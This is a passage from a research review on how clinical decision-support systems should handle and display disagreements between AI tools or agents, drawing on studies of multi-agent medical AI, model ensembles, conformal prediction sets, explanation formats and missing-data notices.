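In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do when they can't obtain new facts. Their audit, MedAgentAudit, covered six designs for groups of medical agents. Some designs assign specialist roles. In some, a lead agent writes the final answer, while one uses a vote weighted by confidence. The researchers ran each design with four language models on 100 questions from each of six medical question sets, three of text and three about images, for a total of 14,400 cases.

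The researchers had a language model look for problems in 720 earlier discussions, and two clinical experts sorted the problems into ten types of failure. Another language model, the auditor, then checked for each type at fixed points in the 14,400 cases, without affecting the discussion.

| What went wrong | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the case | 98.42% |
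| An agent did not reason like the specialist it was meant to be | 42.73% |
| The final answer relied on an agent's role or style, not on evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| The assigned specialties did not suit the case | 22.71% |
| The conclusion changed between rounds although the facts had not | 18.53% |
| An agent misread basic facts | 16.63% |
| Agents left contradictory claims unresolved | 9.33% |
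| The final answer ignored contradictions in the reasons behind it | 5.48% |
| A wrong majority overrode a correct minority | 5.11% |
| An agent ignored or misused the image or other input | 4.59% |

(Some rates cover only the designs or cases in which that failure was possible.)

The highest figure, 98.42%, is probably not the most worrying, because it includes every case in which any agent repeated itself even once. Repetition also does no harm when the first answer was right. But the auditor found repetition in 86.89% of individual checks, which is far too often for the agents' agreement to count as a series of independent opinions.

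The cases in which a correct minority was overruled matter more, because the system produced the right answer and then discarded it. In one case, an agent correctly identified enlarged fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain, but two others classified them as normal, and so did the final answer. This failure affected only about 5% of cases overall, partly because it can happen only when the agents disagree and the minority is right. The rate was 17% to 19% when a lead agent combined the agents' answers in a second or third round.

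Authority bias also rose, from 35% of first-round summaries to 69% of third-round ones. Longer discussions may not be the cause, since the cases that reach a third round are mostly those the agents could not settle earlier. But the bias is hard to defend in any round, because all the agents in a discussion were copies of the same model and their specialty labels added no expertise. In one case about a pelvic CT scan, two agents kept their answer, but the system followed a third because it was labelled "Radiology".

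The rates are approximate. Clinical experts reviewed 400 of the auditor's judgments, rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported, and found 6 it had missed.

Discussion did not reliably improve accuracy either. Across the six designs and four models, a group of agents did better than the same model working alone in 57 of 144 comparisons, equally well in 17 and worse in 70. All six designs raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on a set of difficult exam questions from 66% to between 69% and 73%, but lowered GPT-5.2's score on questions about research papers from 77% to between 67% and 72%. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

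Groups of different models might do better, and exam questions leave out much of what happens in a hospital. Even so, these results are a poor basis for letting agents settle a conflict between two diagnostic tools and report only the outcome. The doctor would see one confident answer and might never learn that one of the tools had flagged a cancer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues recommend that such systems also show clinicians the votes, the dissenting reasons and any changes between rounds, and that clinicians treat even a unanimous answer as a hypothesis to check.

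### Show every answer

A system can also leave the disagreement for the doctor to judge. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes a way to do this. MEDLEY sends the same case to many models in parallel, and no model receives another's answer. In a demonstration with more than 30 language models, each returned a list of possible diagnoses with standard disease codes and confidence scores.

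The software then counts how many models named each diagnosis. A diagnosis is "primary" if at least 30% of the models named it, "alternative" if 10% to 29% did, and a "minority" output if fewer than 10% did. With 30 models, a primary diagnosis needs at least nine, and a minority output comes from one or two. A language model organises the results into a report that keeps all three groups and gives background on the model behind each answer, such as its origin and known weaknesses.

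Abtahi and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented patient, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin with chest pain, tiredness and intermittent fever. Three models suggest inflammation of the heart muscle, inflammation of the sac around the heart, and anxiety. A fourth, trained on patients from the region, suggests familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that doctors elsewhere may rarely see. A vote could discard that answer, but MEDLEY would show it with a note about the model's training.

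The demonstration gives less reason to trust such notes. On a similar case, European models mentioned familial Mediterranean fever an average of 2.0 times each and American models 5.6 times, although the European models might have seemed more reliable on a Mediterranean disease. A model's country of origin is a weak substitute for evidence of how well it diagnoses a particular condition.

All 12 test cases were synthetic, and no clinicians used the system. In the 2026 journal version, Abtahi and colleagues still describe it as "not yet a validated clinical tool". In 6 of the 12 cases, most models favoured a diagnosis other than the disease the case was named after. For example, 95% of the models favoured heart failure in the case named "sarcoidosis", and 90% favoured post-traumatic stress disorder in the one named "Wilson's disease". Abtahi and colleagues do not explain this. If the models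 were wrong, these cases strongly support showing minority outputs, but the case names and results may simply not match.

### Are rare answers insights or errors?

A diagnosis that only one model in 30 suggests may be a mistake. Abtahi and colleagues accept this, and propose that doctors treat even invented or unsupported outputs as hypotheses to check. Checking them all could be a lot of work. In a case of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, 53% of the models favoured the right diagnosis, but they also produced 58 alternatives between them, some implausible.

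MedAgentAudit shows that minority answers are sometimes right but does not report how often they are wrong, and a doctor needs to know both. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients with certain symptoms has a rare disease, and that MEDLEY lists it as a minority output for half of the patients who have it and 2% of those who don't. The listing would then have a likelihood ratio of 25 and raise a patient's risk from 0.1% to about 2.4%, so about 40 of every 41 such listings would be wrong.

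Whether a 2.4% risk deserves attention depends on the disease. It could easily justify a cheap blood test for a dangerous, treatable disease, but probably not a biopsy for a mild one. A system that shows every minority output leaves the doctor to make this judgment dozens of times for one patient.

Two tools give the doctor only two answers, so the number is less of a problem. But the doctor still has to work out what to do next. The sepsis physicians who saw several options made no better decisions than those without advice, and lay people gained nothing from five AIs that split three to two.

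### Show only the conflicts that could change care

A more selective system would show a conflict only if the two answers lead to different care. If one tool labels a shadow "opacity" and the other "atelectasis", but the patient needs a CT scan either way, the system doesn't need to show the difference. If one answer calls for a CT scan and the other would send the patient home, the doctor needs to see both.

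Sanchez and colleagues designed a detailed version of this policy for disagreements between DrAid and a radiologist. For each finding, one model predicts whether the radiologist will disagree with DrAid. The researchers and medical experts had already graded each finding's clinical significance as high or low. The prediction and the grade together determine how the finding appears.

| Prediction | Clinical significance | What happens to the finding |
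|---|---|---|
| Radiologist will disagree with DrAid | High | The radiologist must answer yes or no before submitting the report |
| Radiologist will disagree with DrAid | Low | The radiologist sees it but does not have to respond |
| Both will say it is present | Either | It goes into the report unless the radiologist removes it |
| Both will say it is absent | Either | It stays hidden unless the radiologist searches for it |

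Suppose a patient arrives after a car crash with chest pain and DrAid finds no air around the lung. If the system predicts that the radiologist will disagree, it puts "air around the lung" at the top of the list without showing DrAid's conclusion.

A disagreement then goes to a second reader if the radiologist rejects DrAid's answer about a significant finding and another model rates that answer as trustworthy. The second reader gets a neutral question, such as whether the patient has air around the lung, and does not see the AI's answer or the first radiologist's. Neutral wording is also a sensible precaution when tools conflict with each other.

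The researchers used random draws to simulate the model that predicts disagreement and the one that rates trustworthiness, neither of which they built. They estimated the effect on workload using their own guesses about how long each task takes. They assumed that the system would predict 80% of disagreements and would wrongly predict disagreement in 3% of the cases where radiologist and tool agreed. Workload fell by 4.8% if 5% of the disagreements about significant findings went to a second reader. It rose by 12% if the rate of wrong predictions was 10% instead of 3%, and by 6.7% if all disagreements about significant findings went to a second reader.

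The disagreement rates that Sanchez and colleagues list for DrAid's 20 findings, counting "no finding" as one, add up to about one disagreement per X-ray. The grading of clinical significance therefore has to remove most disagreements. Sanchez and colleagues describe disagreement as rare, but they are referring to the average rate per finding, which they give as 6.5% although the listed rates average 5.3%.

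*CheXthought* trained a model to predict disagreement from chest X-rays, both among human readers and between humans and AI. In a test on 300 images, the model overestimated disagreement for several findings, the kind of error that adds most to the workload. Predictions may also go out of date. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists' disagreement with a tool for detecting blood clots in the lung fell sharply in the first two years of use. A model trained on the early reports would predict conflicts that no longer occur.

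A hospital with two tools can avoid this difficulty by running both and comparing their answers, much as the Stanford monitoring system compares a product with five submodels. Someone still has to decide which differences matter, and that can depend on why the doctor ordered the X-ray. Sanchez and colleagues graded "medical device" as a low-significance finding, but it is important when the X-ray is meant to check that a device is in the right place.

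The greatest danger of showing only the conflicts is that both tools can make the same mistake. If both miss the same cancer, the system has no conflict to show. If both make the same false finding and the system adds it to the report automatically, the radiologist has less reason to question it. A hospital can limit the harm by also sending a human reader a random sample of cases where the tools agree.

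### Can another reader settle it?

Sending a conflict to another reader makes sense only if neither side should win automatically. A Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, suggests that neither should for mammograms. Experienced consultants and an AI tool disagreed on 319 readings, of which the AI got 174 right and the consultants 145.

Whether the AI or the consultant reported the cancer made more difference. The AI was right in 157 of the 236 readings (67%) where only it reported a cancer, and the consultant was right in 66 of the 83 (80%) where only the consultant did. Both percentages would be much lower in ordinary screening, because very few people who attend have cancer, whereas 223 of these 319 disputed readings involved a cancer.

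The reader's experience mattered too. The AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents and 55% of those with consultants. A hospital that sends conflicts to whoever is free may therefore gain little if that person is less accurate than the tools. The study compared one AI with human readers, so it does not show how well a third party would judge between two tools.

### Which policy suits which setting?

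The best policy depends on how much time the doctor has, how many patients there are and whether more information is available. In an emergency, a discussion among agents or a long list of possibilities could delay treatment. In screening, even a small rate of unnecessary second readings affects thousands of healthy people. When a patient's illness has puzzled several doctors, an unusual suggestion may be useful, and there is usually time to test it.

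The recommendations in the table are inferences from the evidence above. No trial has tested them on clinicians with two conflicting tools.

| Setting | Policy that seems to fit best | What to do about a conflict | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, such as a suspected stroke | One tool, chosen by local testing | If a second tool is running, show a conflict only if it would change immediate treatment, and call another reader if one can answer in time | Nothing exposes the chosen tool's errors |
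| Screening, such as mammograms | Two tools, with selective display | Send conflicts that could change care to an experienced reader, with a neutral question | Too many second readings, and errors that both tools share |
| Complex diagnosis | Every answer, collected separately and grouped by support | Look for a question or test that would separate the leading diagnoses, and follow up rare suggestions that are dangerous and easy to check | Time and tests spent on plain errors |

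## How should uncertainty and dissent appear on the screen?

A hospital that decides to show a conflict must also choose how to display it. The smoker's doctor could see "90%" twice, two lists of possible diagnoses, or an argument for each side, and the format might change the doctor's decision. Researchers have tested several of these formats, but nearly always with a single AI system, and some of the clearest results come from studies of people with no medical training.

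### Numbers, words and track records

The simplest display shows how often a tool is right overall. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the most common approach in practice and argue that it does not improve decisions. Their evidence is an experiment with 272 people that Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) first reported in *Beyond Predictions*. The participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians, and they guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

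Each participant judged 40 profiles. The AI was right about 32 of them, and the groups differed in what they saw.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the AI's overall accuracy, and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

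Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they answered fewer than two more questions correctly out of 40. Participants also learned after every guess whether they were right, and doctors rarely get that feedback.

The researchers calculated accuracy on similar people by training a second model to identify where the first tended to make mistakes. The second model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed the share of the person's group that the AI had classified correctly. A hospital could do something similar with X-rays. If one of two conflicting tools had often been wrong about patients with scarred lungs, a doctor treating such a patient would have a reason to prefer the other. The experiment had only one AI, so it did not test this.

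The detailed results give little support for Gurney, Wang and colleagues' claim that showing the AI's accuracy on similar people was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In half of the AI's errors, both its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were misleadingly high. The odds that participants followed these errors were 1.9 times as high when they saw the accuracy figure as when they saw only the answer, and 2.8 times as high when they saw the confidence score, though the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. In the other half, where both figures were low, each display helped participants reject the errors, cutting the odds that they followed them by about 40%.

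Whether a confidence score helps seems to depend on its calibration. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, describes a study in which well-calibrated scores made decisions more accurate, while badly calibrated ones led people to follow wrong advice or reject good advice. A hospital that has not checked a tool's confidence scores against its own patients would probably do better to hide them.

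Describing risk in words avoids false precision, but the words can be too vague to act on. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, interviewed nine emergency physicians about software for treating injured children. One said that "medium risk" would leave them wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?" In a separate survey of 19 physicians at the same hospital, 17 wanted to see a recommended treatment and 15 wanted a probability. Only three wanted details of the model's performance, so a track record may have to be very short for doctors to read it.

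A range such as "20% to 37%" would show how uncertain an estimate is. None of these experiments tested whether clinicians understand ranges or make better decisions with them.

### A common scale

A hospital could put two tools on the same scale by running both on past patients whose outcomes it knows. The screen would then replace each tool's score with the percentage of past patients with that score who turned out to have cancer.

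In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, Tool A flagged 170 people, of whom 80 had cancer, and Tool B cleared 850, of whom 40 had cancer. The smoker's doctor would see that 47% of the patients Tool A flags and 5% of those Tool B clears have cancer, instead of seeing two scores of 90%.

The doctor would still have to combine the two figures, which few people can do in their head. The screen could more simply show what happened to earlier patients when the tools disagreed in the same way. If the tools' errors are independent, A would flag and B would clear 113 of the 1,000 patients, and 32 of those 113 (28%) would have cancer. With only 113 patients, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 37%.

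This is only a proposal. At Sheffield's cancer rate, 1,000 patients would include just four or five cancers with this split, so a small hospital would need to pool its results with others.

### A set of possible diagnoses

A screen can also list every diagnosis that remains plausible. If the two chatbots in the earlier example had each listed both pneumonia and a blood clot, the doctor would have seen that they agreed.

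Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long such a list should be. A developer runs the model on patients with known diagnoses who were not in its training data, and records the probability it gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. The developer then picks a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities reach. With 99 patients, the cutoff is the 90th-highest probability. If the cutoff is 15%, the software lists every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15% for a new patient.

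*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* gives the resulting guarantee as a formula:

P(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate that the user accepts, such as 0.1 for a 90% set. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose set at the 95% level contains two diseases, B and D. Doctors can choose a higher level, but the sets then tend to get longer.

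The guarantee assumes that new patients resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. It is also only an average, so 90% sets could contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of common cases but 60% of rare ones. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians could be encouraged to rely on too few calibration patients because the guarantee formally holds for any number of them. It holds because it averages over all the groups of patients a developer might have drawn, but a hospital has only one group. With 19 calibration patients, there is about a one in twenty chance that a "90%" set will contain the correct diagnosis for fewer than 77% of future patients. With 999 patients, that threshold rises to about 88%.

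Results also vary between models. *Mind the Gap* (2025) built sets from the answers of three open language models to multiple-choice medical questions. On questions about diagnosis, the three models' sets contained the right answer 85%, 90% and 95% of the time, and averaged between 1.1 and 1.4 options. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

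Nobody appears to have tested whether these sets help clinicians make a diagnosis. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), people were more accurate on three tasks with conformal sets than with lists of a fixed length, probably because a longer set showed them that the model was unsure. The sets did not always make them faster. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is unclear how best to use a set, because the guarantee does not indicate which listed answer to prefer. One remedy is to show probabilities as well, as in a prototype that predicts whether lung cancer patients will respond to treatment. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* recommends reading a set that contains both outcomes as a sign that the measurements are not enough to predict the response. The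 patient then needs closer monitoring or another test rather than a change of treatment.

Sets would resolve some conflicts between tools, such as the one over pneumonia and the clot, but not a direct contradiction. Suppose both tools in the smoker's case produce 90% sets, and A's set contains only "nodule" while B's contains only "no nodule". Exactly one is right, and the 90% guarantee does not show which.

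### Explaining the answer

Many tools explain an answer by showing what supports it. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a local explanation, which put a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a global one, which showed similar images from earlier patients.

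| AI's advice | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box helped more when the advice was right, but neither explanation protected physicians from wrong advice. The small difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. RSNA gives no figure for the same X-rays without AI, so some of those errors may have happened anyway. Physicians also accepted advice more quickly when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong.

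Displaying two conflicting results could make this worse. Tool A can draw a box around the nodule, but Tool B found nothing to outline. The screen would then show evidence only for A's result, and the doctor might favour A for that reason alone.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that primary care clinicians diagnosing skin diseases generally recognised the AI's mistakes in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They did best when shown only the AI's prediction and confidence level, and explanations written by a language model helped them least. People without medical training trusted such explanations whether they were right or wrong. Zewe gives no figures that would explain why these clinicians resisted wrong advice and those in the X-ray study did not.

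### Reasons for and against each diagnosis

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that software should show the evidence for and against a possible diagnosis the user picks, instead of recommending an answer and then defending it. Miller calls this approach evaluative AI. The software may also filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user decides which to explore.

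The weight of evidence, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, is one way to measure that evidence. It is positive when a finding favours a diagnosis and negative when a finding counts against it, so a screen can draw the weights as bars pointing in opposite directions. In the smoker's case, Tool A's flag has a likelihood ratio of 8 and Tool B's negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.44. A's bar would be about two and a half times as long as B's, so the doctor could see at a glance that the two results do not cancel out. If the tools share errors, B's bar should be even shorter.

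*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a system of this kind outside medicine. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation and relied on the AI less, but they also rejected slightly more good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement. Everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer to decide, and many looked at the evidence only superficially. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) demonstrates a version that displays evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, but a demonstration can't show whether doctors would use it well.

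Displaying arguments might help doctors get better at making decisions on their own, a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make. In the 628-person study, people who saw these explanations improved more at making decisions on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, with no loss of accuracy while the AI was helping. If this also holds for doctors, they may be better prepared for cases in which both tools are wrong.

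### The judicial protocol

Federico Cabitza's research group in Milan has tested a "judicial" protocol, in which the doctor acts as a judge and hears a case for each side. In Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), *From Oracular to Judicial*, eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. They first recorded their own diagnosis, then saw two maps of the same image, one highlighting areas that supported a fracture and the other areas that supported no fracture. They could then change their answer.

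Experienced clinicians improved significantly (p = 0.045), but less experienced ones did not. The researchers suggest two explanations may have been too much for the less experienced group to take in. Everyone gave an unaided answer first, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the X-ray twice. A fairer test would give another group a second look without the maps.

Fregosi, who worked on the protocol, explains that its arguments are meant to persuade and are not necessarily factual. This makes sense if the aim is to get doctors to think, but a more basic worry is that one of the two arguments always supports a wrong diagnosis, and the software makes it as convincing as it can. Fregosi also reports that misleading explanations can make decisions worse even when the AI's advice is correct.

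A gentler version uses real cases as arguments. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedists diagnosed 18 spine X-rays. After each answer, the software showed the two most similar past cases with the same diagnosis and the most similar case with the opposite one, but gave no advice. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.53). The orthopaedists changed only 16 of 288 answers, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. None of the six residents became more accurate, yet residents rated the display as more useful than specialists did. Doctors' opinions of a design are therefore a poor guide to whether it works.

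Another study from the Milan group comes closest to the problem of two conflicting tools. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes an "antagonist" protocol in which two separate systems each argue for a different diagnosis. The study compares this protocol with a single system that presents both diagnoses and with an ordinary system that recommends one. The participants are clinicians and medical students, and the cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers were still collecting data in 2025.

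In the plan for the study, Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce the most accurate decisions, because it is the easiest to use. Doctors may also see two systems that disagree as more legitimate than one that contradicts itself, much as they would accept that two experts can differ. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the design, which is that everyone uses the ordinary system first, so practice or tiredness could affect the results with the competing arguments.

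### Information with or without a recommendation

Arguments for both sides take time to read, which an emergency doctor may not have. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians from six US health systems 12 simulated cases of injured children. For each case, the clinicians heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

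Each clinician handled some cases without AI, some with a display that summarised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones, and some with a display that added a risk level and a recommendation for each treatment. Each clinician was due to receive 12 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | p |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.33 |
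| Information and recommendations, against no AI | 1.80 | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.15 |

Only the display that combined information with recommendations significantly improved decisions, but it did not differ significantly from the display with information alone, so the experiment doesn't prove that the recommendations made the difference. The timing adds to the doubt, because the recommendations appeared only after the spoken report, and in about a third of decisions the clinician had already answered and moved on. Clinicians corrected only 15 wrong answers after seeing a correct recommendation, and switched to a wrong answer twice after seeing an incorrect one. Neither display made them slower.

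Eighteen clinicians took the recommendations into account and 12 ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. A surgeon called the experience "discomfiting".

When two tools conflict, neither tool's recommendation can serve as the system's advice. A hospital could still provide advice by setting its own rule in advance, such as offering a CT scan to any patient whose estimated risk of cancer is above 5%. In the smoker's case, the screen could then show both results and the hospital's recommendation.

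### Whether the doctor answers first

Many designers want doctors to commit to a view before they see any AI output, hoping this will stop them from adopting the AI's answer. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people who saw an AI explanation before making their own diagnosis did defer to it more.

Examining a case before seeing the AI's advice may not be enough. The physicians in the chest X-ray study did this, and most still got the diagnosis wrong when the advice was wrong. Answering first can also lead people to reject correct advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer before seeing AI advice, or wait for it, became less likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, and found such systems less useful.

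The most direct test with doctors is the trial of 70 US physicians that Bihorac described, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). One group saw the AI's diagnoses first, and another entered their own first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.22). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026). Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored without AI, but that figure comes from the doctor-first group's initial answers, so a second attempt may explain part of that group's improvement.

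The AI did well on these cases, scoring 87% on its own, which favours any design that encourages doctors to follow it. When two tools contradict each other, doctors have no single answer to follow, so they gain less from seeing the tools' answers first. If doctors record their own opinion first, they also have a third judgment that neither tool has influenced. The risk is that they will then side with whichever tool agrees with them. For routine X-rays, a quick "yes", "no" or "unsure" about the disputed finding is probably enough, and the "unsure" option means doctors don't have to defend a guess.

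### Order and labels

If a screen lists answers by confidence, the tool with the most inflated scores will usually come first. Listing the most dangerous diagnosis first makes it harder to miss, but may encourage needless tests. There is little evidence on how to order two tools' answers, and the trials of whether the doctor or the AI should go first do not resolve the question. A side-by-side layout at least avoids presenting one tool's result as the main answer and the other's as an objection.

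Everett and colleagues tested a system that combined the doctor's and the AI's lists of diagnoses in a table after both had given them. The table labeled each diagnosis as coming from the doctor, the AI or both, with brief points for and against it. Among doctors who answered before the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The trial did not include a version without labels, so it can't show whether the labels helped.

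Doctors can easily misread a label such as "1 of 10 models" as a 10% chance that the diagnosis is right. The models may share training data and errors, so the count is not a probability. From the word "minority", a doctor learns that an answer is unpopular but not whether it matters. When few models suggest a disease, the label could instead show how dangerous the disease is and which test would rule it out. With only two tools there is no minority, and the screen should not create one by counting an older version of the same product as a third vote.

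Labels also add clutter. Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven intensive care doctors and nurses for *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians wanted to see the evidence behind a recommendation, but they preferred a layered display, with a simple first view and more detail for those who want it. They also did not want another separate system to check.

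### A screen for the chest X-ray

The table describes a possible screen for the smoker's X-ray. The figures come from the invented example of 1,000 patients, which assumes independent errors. "Tested" means that researchers have tried something similar, not that it worked or that anyone has tried it with two conflicting tools.

| Element | What the doctor sees | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
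| First opinion | "Is there a suspicious nodule? Yes / No / Unsure", before any AI result | Tested with physicians, with mixed results |
| Notice of conflict | "The tools disagree about a nodule. This affects whether the patient needs a CT scan." | Proposed |
| Results side by side | "Tool A: suspicious nodule. Tool B: no suspicious nodule." | Proposed; a study with clinicians was under way in 2025 |
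| Each tool's record | "Cancer found in 47% of patients flagged by A and 5% of those cleared by B" | Accuracy on similar cases tested with lay people and one AI; the common scale is only proposed |
| Record of this split | "32 of 113 earlier patients with these results had cancer (28%; likely range 20% to 37%)" | Proposed |
| Location | A's box, hidden until the doctor clicks, with the same area marked as clear by B | Boxes tested with physicians; hiding them and marking B's result are proposed |
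| Arguments | Similar past X-rays with and without cancer | Tested with 16 orthopaedists, with no significant gain |
| Next step | "Hospital rule: offer CT if the risk is above 5%" | Recommendations tested in simulated emergencies; a rule for conflicts is proposed |
| Details | Versions, thresholds and original scores, on request | Layered detail requested in interviews, not tested |

The two 90% scores appear only in the details because they are the least useful numbers available and the easiest to misread. The screen also does not list possible diagnoses. For a yes/no question about one nodule, a list containing both answers would show only that the question is open. A list would be more useful for the cause of the cough.

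Of the elements on the screen, the record of earlier patients with the same split helps the doctor most but has the least evidence behind it. A hospital that can't yet supply that figure should leave the space blank instead of filling it with an average of the two scores. The doctor would still see the conflict, each tool's own record and the suggested next step.

Even this screen may be too much to read for a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day. The first five elements and the next step could fit into a few lines, and the radiologist could click to see the rest.

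## How should a system show what information is missing?

Two tools can reach opposite conclusions because one had a blood result, an earlier scan or part of the patient's history that the other lacked. If the screen shows only the conclusions, the doctor may try to work out which tool is better, even though each reached a reasonable conclusion from the data it had.

Missing information can change a diagnosis considerably. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, removed one type of information at a time from written cases and asked Llama 3.3, an open language model, for a diagnosis. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results and by 16.6 without imaging results. Removing the symptoms lowered accuracy by about 7 points, as did removing the physical examination. The test used a single, older model, but losses this large suggest that two copies of the same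 tool could easily disagree if only one had the laboratory results.

If both tools accept the same kinds of data, the simplest check is to run them again on the same information. If the conflict disappears, the missing data probably caused it. This won't work for every pair of tools, because some, such as image readers, can't process a doctor's notes.

### Four kinds of gap

A tool may lack information for four reasons, which call for different messages and different responses. The messages in the table are suggestions.

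| Gap | What the screen could show | What the doctor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has collected the data | "No lactate result. Score uses pulse, temperature and age only." | Order the test if it could change treatment |
| The hospital has the data, but the tool did not receive them | "Used: blood results from 06:10. Not used: notes, earlier scans." | Read the notes, or rerun the tool with them |
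| The input is too poor to use | "No result: image too blurred." | Repeat the scan or ask a person to read it |
| The patient is unlike those in the tool's development data | "Tested only on adults. This patient is 15." | Give the result little weight, or ask a specialist |

The times matter because a conflict between tools that used results from different hours may only reflect a change in the patient.

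The software should take the list of inputs from its own record of the data it received. A language model asked to write the list could include a test that nobody had done, like the invented muscle test in the Lahore trial.

A tool can also produce a score when much of its usual data is missing. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues warn in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) that a patient without obvious signs of sepsis may then get a low score, which could falsely reassure staff. If a second tool with more data gives a high score, the doctor needs to know that the low score was based on very little data.

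### Using data the hospital already has

Information already in the patient's record is usually the easiest to add. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes adding information from doctors' notes to COMPOSER, a sepsis tool that used laboratory results and vital signs but not the notes. When COMPOSER's score was between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searched the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The system then raised an alert only if severe sepsis was among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggested a bacterial infection. Scores above 0.75 raised an alert without this step.

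The researchers ran the system in two San Diego emergency departments and analysed 754 visits. Adding the notes raised the positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. Some of the improvement may have come from the thresholds, because COMPOSER alone used a different alert threshold, 0.6. But a simpler way of using the notes, with the same thresholds as the full system, reached only 36.3%, so the way the system used the notes also mattered.

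### When a tool rejects the scan

EchoGo Pro reads stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart at rest and while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. Doctors use them to look for coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the vessels that supply the heart. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) compared the tool's results with clinicians' readings for 854 participants in PROTEUS, a British trial.

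| Clinician's reading | EchoGo Pro: high risk | EchoGo Pro: low risk | EchoGo Pro: scan rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of disease | 38 | 77 | 38 | 153 |
| No signs of disease | 36 | 474 | 181 | 691 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

EchoGo Pro rejected 222 scans (26.1%), while clinicians found 10 (1.2%) inconclusive. Clinicians saw signs of disease in 17% of the rejected scans and 18% of the others, so a rejection was almost no indication of whether the patient was ill. A screen that displayed rejected scans as "no disease found" would mislabel about a quarter of the patients in whom clinicians saw disease.

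The true rejection rate is uncertain. Mahdavi and colleagues also describe the 222 as including reports that arrived late, which would make the rate lower. But the rate could be higher in ordinary use, because a clinician at one of the trial hospitals said in an interview that staff sent only their clearest images (Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues, 2025, *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*).

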